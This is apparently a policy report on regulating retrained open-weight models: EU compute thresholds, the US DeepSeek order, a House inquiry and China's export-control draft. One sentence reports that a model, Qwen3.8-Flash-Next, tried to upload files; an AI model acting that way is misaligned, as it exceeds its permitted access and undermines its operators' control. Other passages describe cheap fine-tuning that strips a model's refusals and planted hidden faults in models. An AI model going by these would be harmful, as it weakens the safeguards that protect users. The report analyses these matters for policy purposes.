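| Customer of a host | Can detect many substitutions from answers; needs the host's help for attestation or cryptographic proofs | Can detect some changes, but usually can't read the system prompt | Can test the service she uses, including its filters |
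| First developer | Can test public services as a customer would; can't see private copies | Can recommend settings, but can't enforce them on downloaded copies | Gets no logs from other people's machines and depends on reports |
| Regulator | Can check the files or machines that the host shows | Can read the records that the host provides | Can test public services and any copy it obtains, but can't see private use unless the host reveals it |

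## Who answers for a derivative and what the rules ask them to show

A hospital that runs Arete-27B relies on Alibaba, which trained the base model, and on Nous Research, which retrained it. Neither company chose the hospital's system prompt or can see how its staff use the model. If the model leaves a patient's allergy out of a summary, any of the three could be at fault. Lawmakers have to decide which of them must keep records, run tests or disclose what they did, and the European Union, the United States and China have answered this very differently.

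### The European Union's one-third test

The EU's AI Act makes the provider, the party that develops a general-purpose model and places it on the European market, responsible for meeting its duties for such models. A provider must document the model, publish a summary of its training content and adopt a copyright policy. Releasing the weights under a free and open-source licence removes most of the documentation duty, unless the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

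A hospital that only runs a model isn't its provider. The Act regulates finished products and their uses separately from models, with stricter duties for riskier uses. It's harder to decide who counts as the provider when a company like Nous Research changes somebody else's model and publishes the result.

The European Commission addressed this case in guidelines published in July 2025. A company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one if it causes a "significant change" in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, as WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains. The main sign of such a change is the amount of computing used:

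modifier's training compute > ⅓ × original model's training compute

In other words, the modifier's share has to exceed a quarter of the combined total.

If a modifier doesn't know and can't estimate how much computation the original developer used, it uses a fixed threshold instead, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. The threshold is one third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model poses systemic risk and one third of 10²³ if it doesn't.

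A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes, summarise only the data it added and apply its copyright policy only to that data. But if the original model poses systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the duties for systemic-risk models, including notifying the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The threshold doesn't apply to the original provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that when the original provider fine-tunes its own model, the result still counts as the same model.

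The guidelines are not binding (Paul, Weiss, *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*, 2025), and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. A change above the one-third figure is generally presumed to be significant, but each case is assessed individually (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). A regulator could therefore argue that a smaller modification also created a new model.

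### Composer 2 and Arete-27B under the test

Cursor says its retraining took about three times as much computing as the base model had, which puts Composer 2 at about nine times the threshold. If Cursor offers Composer 2 in the EU, the company is presumed to be the provider of a new model. Its duties then depend on whether Kimi K2.5 poses systemic risk. Moonshot would have reached 10²⁵ operations after training on about 52 trillion tokens, counting six operations for each of the 32 billion weights used per token.

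The retraining that produced Arete-27B took about 8.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. If Nous Research can't estimate how much computing Alibaba used, its threshold is one third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²², which is about 3,900 times what the retraining took. At the chip prices assumed earlier, reaching the threshold would have cost Nous Research about $70,000 instead of $18.

Nous Research could probably estimate the original model's training compute, though. If Alibaba trained Qwen3.8-27B on 36 trillion tokens, as it did the earlier Qwen3 models, its training took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. One third of that is nearly 60 times the fallback threshold. Makers of derivatives can therefore face a much lower threshold when the original developer keeps its records private.

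| Change to the model | Added computing | Position against the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | About 3 times the base's | 9 times above |
| Composer 2.5, if Cursor's share was 85% | About 5.7 times the base's | 17 times above |
| Arete-27B | 8.6 × 10¹⁸ operations | 3,900 times below the fallback |
| Merge or direct weight edit | No training | Can't reach it |

The test therefore applies to a company that made a model much better at programming, but not to one that replaced a model's answers about Chinese politics. Even the broader definition may not cover Arete-27B, because a change in stated views isn't obviously a change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

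A more serious gap is that the computing test can miss the removal of safeguards. Reducing one Zhipu model's refusals from about 95% to between 3% and 6% cost $4,400, according to a US congressional report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). At $3 an hour, that would pay for roughly 2 × 10²¹ operations, about one-sixteenth of the lower fallback threshold and 1/1,600 of the higher one. Such a change could well increase systemic risk, so the written definition might cover it even though the computing test does not.

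There are still good reasons to base the threshold on the amount of computing used in training. The Act already uses this measure to presume systemic risk, and a maker can calculate it from its own records before release, without anyone having to agree on which behaviour to test. A threshold also spares thousands of hobbyists from legal duties they could not realistically meet, which fits the Act's aim of encouraging the use of AI as well as controlling it.

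A regulator could instead require a fixed set of tests before and after retraining, and treat the derivative as new if the results changed by more than a set amount. This would follow the Commission's definition more closely and could catch the removal of safeguards. But a maker wouldn't know its duties until the training was finished, and it could train the model to pass a public test. Or the regulator could ask every maker for a short statement of the base model, data and method, with no threshold. Nous Research has already published more than that. But most of the statements would describe models that hardly anyone runs.

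### The American order against DeepSeek

In the United States, the rule with the clearest effect on derivatives depends on who made the base model. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and stop buying them. Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed the order on 24 July 2026, and it took effect that day. Many reports date it to October, when DHS made it public.

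Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) quotes the order as also covering "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". On a plain reading, that includes a DeepSeek model that another company has retrained and runs on its own servers. The order would therefore cover Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1 and Perplexity's R1 1776, although both companies are American and retrained DeepSeek's model to answer questions that the original model did not answer directly.

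It is less clear whether the order covers a model that was only trained on DeepSeek's answers, such as CTGT's financial model. If CTGT started from another developer's weights, the model contains none of DeepSeek's, but CTGT still used DeepSeek to develop it. "Implementations" could mean the weights, the running service or the published code, and a contractor's duties may depend on which meaning applies.

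A contractor whose contract includes the relevant clause must make a reasonable inquiry into whether it or a subcontractor supplied such a product or used one while doing the work. If it finds one, it must report it within three business days. These duties could therefore apply to a programmer's coding assistant even if the finished software contains no AI. The contractor may not know what the assistant was built from, since a supplier can leave that out, as Cursor did when it launched Composer 2.

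DHS's reasons apply much more to DeepSeek's own service than to a local copy. They include that the service stores user data in China and sends prompts and answers to Chinese servers, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*. An agency that runs the weights on a closed network sends DeepSeek no user data, prompts or answers. DHS also warned that the models themselves might contain malware or other security flaws, but IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that the research DHS cited for this found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, which is very little evidence about the weights.

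Agencies could request exceptions only within 60 days of the order's signing in July, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). That period ended on 22 September, almost a month before the order became public. DHS will review the order every year. It does not apply to national security systems or to private companies working for private customers. It names only DeepSeek, so it doesn't affect Composer 2, Tenet or Arete-27B.

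### The congressional inquiry

In April 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, the company behind Cursor. They asked why the companies had chosen Chinese models and what contact they had had with the developers, according to Jones (2026), in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. In July they added the delivery company DoorDash to the inquiry.

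The final report by the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026), published on 20 November, directly addresses retrained copies. The chairmen write that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products" without any disclosure of its origin. Airbnb, for instance, runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 customer support cases and calls.

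Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, so purchase records would not have revealed their use of the models. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It could replace most of them almost immediately, but replacing one that was built into a larger system might take six months. This is evidence of dependence in one part of DoorDash, but much weaker evidence about the American economy.

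The committees also accept that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). They are still concerned about hidden behaviour and dependence, which changing servers doesn't remove.

Their proposals include a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of a product's AI components. They would also ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with limited waivers. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the proposals would also remove Chinese models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure and bar organisations from buying them with federal cybersecurity grants. If "Chinese model" includes derivatives, the ban would cover Tenet whenever a law firm used it on a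 federal contract.

None of this is law, and new chairs will take over the committees in January because Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. But the idea has support in both parties. In October, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Nick LaLota, a Republican, introduced a bill to keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends, they will have to reintroduce it.

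The inquiry may already have influenced Cursor. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that the company told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". Cursor also had a commercial reason to do so, since it now belongs to SpaceX, which develops its own models.

### Political neutrality in federal purchasing

President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directs US agencies to buy only language models that follow the principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The neutrality principle bars developers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

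This rule applies to a retrained local copy as it does to any other model an agency buys, whichever country the base model comes from. It could still be a problem for Arete-27B because Nous Research says it aims to reinforce Western values. An agency would have to decide whether that aim is an ideological judgement, and whether publishing the training answers makes it visible enough to users.

### China's export measures

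On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export-control catalogue. The ministries took comments on the additions until 15 November. But exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement, including transfers already under way, according to National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026). Press accounts that describe the measures as a draft and those that describe them as already in force are therefore both partly right. On 20 November, the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) still described the registration rule as in effect and the scope of the controls as unsettled.

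Under the draft, a company would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three conditions. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) lists them as at least 10²⁶ training operations, at least two trillion weights, and a place in the world's top ten. No released Chinese model is thought to have reached the first. Four exceed the second, including Kimi K3, the base of Tenet. The third is much vaguer because the draft doesn't name the rankings. They could cover overall performance, specialised skills, safety or number of calls, so a small but popular model could qualify.

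Accounts of the draft differ on which models would need a licence. In the Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the size and ranking conditions apply only to models trained on "important data", information whose leak could endanger national security or the economy. ChinaTalk treats the conditions as sufficient on their own. So does Alex Colville in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, where training on important data is a separate reason for needing a licence. The second reading would require licences for many more models.

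Neither reading gives China control over copies people have already downloaded. The draft excludes technology that is already public, so Harvey can keep using Kimi K3 and anyone can keep retraining Qwen3.8-27B. It places no duties on a foreign company that makes or runs a derivative. It would affect the next base model, which might be released late, in a smaller version or only as a service. According to Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, the restrictions would not cover access to most AI services through a website or programming interface.

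The ministries have promised streamlined approval for open-source releases, including "automatic licensing", but they haven't finished the rules that will determine whether approval is a formality. The interim regime hasn't stopped open releases altogether, since Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, after registration began. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may be meant to cover publishing weights online.

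The proposed licences would also cover important checkpoints, source code and training methods, which outsiders need to trace a fault to its source. If a covered model tried to upload files, as Qwen3.8-Flash-Next did, its developer might need a licence to show foreign auditors the training code. The ministry says the controls are meant to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, but they could make it harder for users abroad to check the models they already have.

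### Rules on origin or rules on behaviour

One reason to judge a derivative by its origin is that testing can't always rule out a rare or triggered fault, so a buyer has reason to ask who could have planted one and who could have ordered them to. In their letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) point to Chinese law that compels companies to give the security authorities "technical support and assistance" on request. Origin is also easier to check than hidden behaviour, because an inspector can compare the derivative's weights with the base model's.

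Garbarino and Moolenaar also warn about dependence on Chinese suppliers. American networks bought cheap equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, and Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. Even a model that behaves perfectly can become unavailable or expensive. China's draft export rules strengthen the argument, since they would let Beijing decide which future models foreign companies can download. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, doubts that buyers will deal with the risk unprompted and expects them to "ignore security and safety issues" to save money. Booz Allen also wants the government to block Chinese models by default.

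The opposing argument is that a base model's country of origin is a poor guide to what a derivative does. Booz Allen's results differed widely between Chinese models, and CrowdStrike found politically linked code flaws in a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained. A rule based only on the starting weights would accept that Llama derivative as American and reject Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1, which was built on DeepSeek's R1.

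In *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (2026), Tom Uren finds the congressional report vague about specific risks. He thinks hard-to-detect faults are probably a problem with any AI system, so companies should manage them wherever a model was made. DoorDash already treats a model's output and proposed actions as untrusted, checks file hashes and uses several overlapping safeguards. These measures would also help against an American model that went wrong. Samm Sacks would look at who runs the server.

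Behaviour rules are also cheaper than a broad ban. Uren cites figures from OpenRouter, a company that directs requests to different models, showing that 60% of its American traffic in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. A broad ban would be expensive until there is a comparable American open-weight model, which is why both Uren and the committees want the United States to build one.

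The two sides are partly arguing about different risks. Controlling the server can keep data from reaching the developer, provided the harness can't send it elsewhere. Tests and security reviews can catch common errors, whatever the cause. Neither approach reduces dependence on a foreign supplier or can rule out a rare planted fault. An origin rule can help with both, so the case for one is strongest in systems where a single failure would be intolerable and nobody can check each output. The case is much weaker for a chatbot that answers holiday guests' questions. In July, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, the chairmen themselves called for "appropriately tailored safeguards in sensitive and high-risk applications", which is a more limited aim than blocking Chinese models everywhere.

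The proposed bill of materials would be useful under either approach, because a buyer needs to know the base model to choose the right tests. Somebody would still have to decide how far back the list should go. For Arete-27B, it would start with Qwen3.8-27B and should probably also include the teacher model, Inkling, and therefore Kimi K2.5, which supplied some of Inkling's training data. Even if Nous Research had started from American weights, a complete list would have included a Chinese model, Kimi K2.5.
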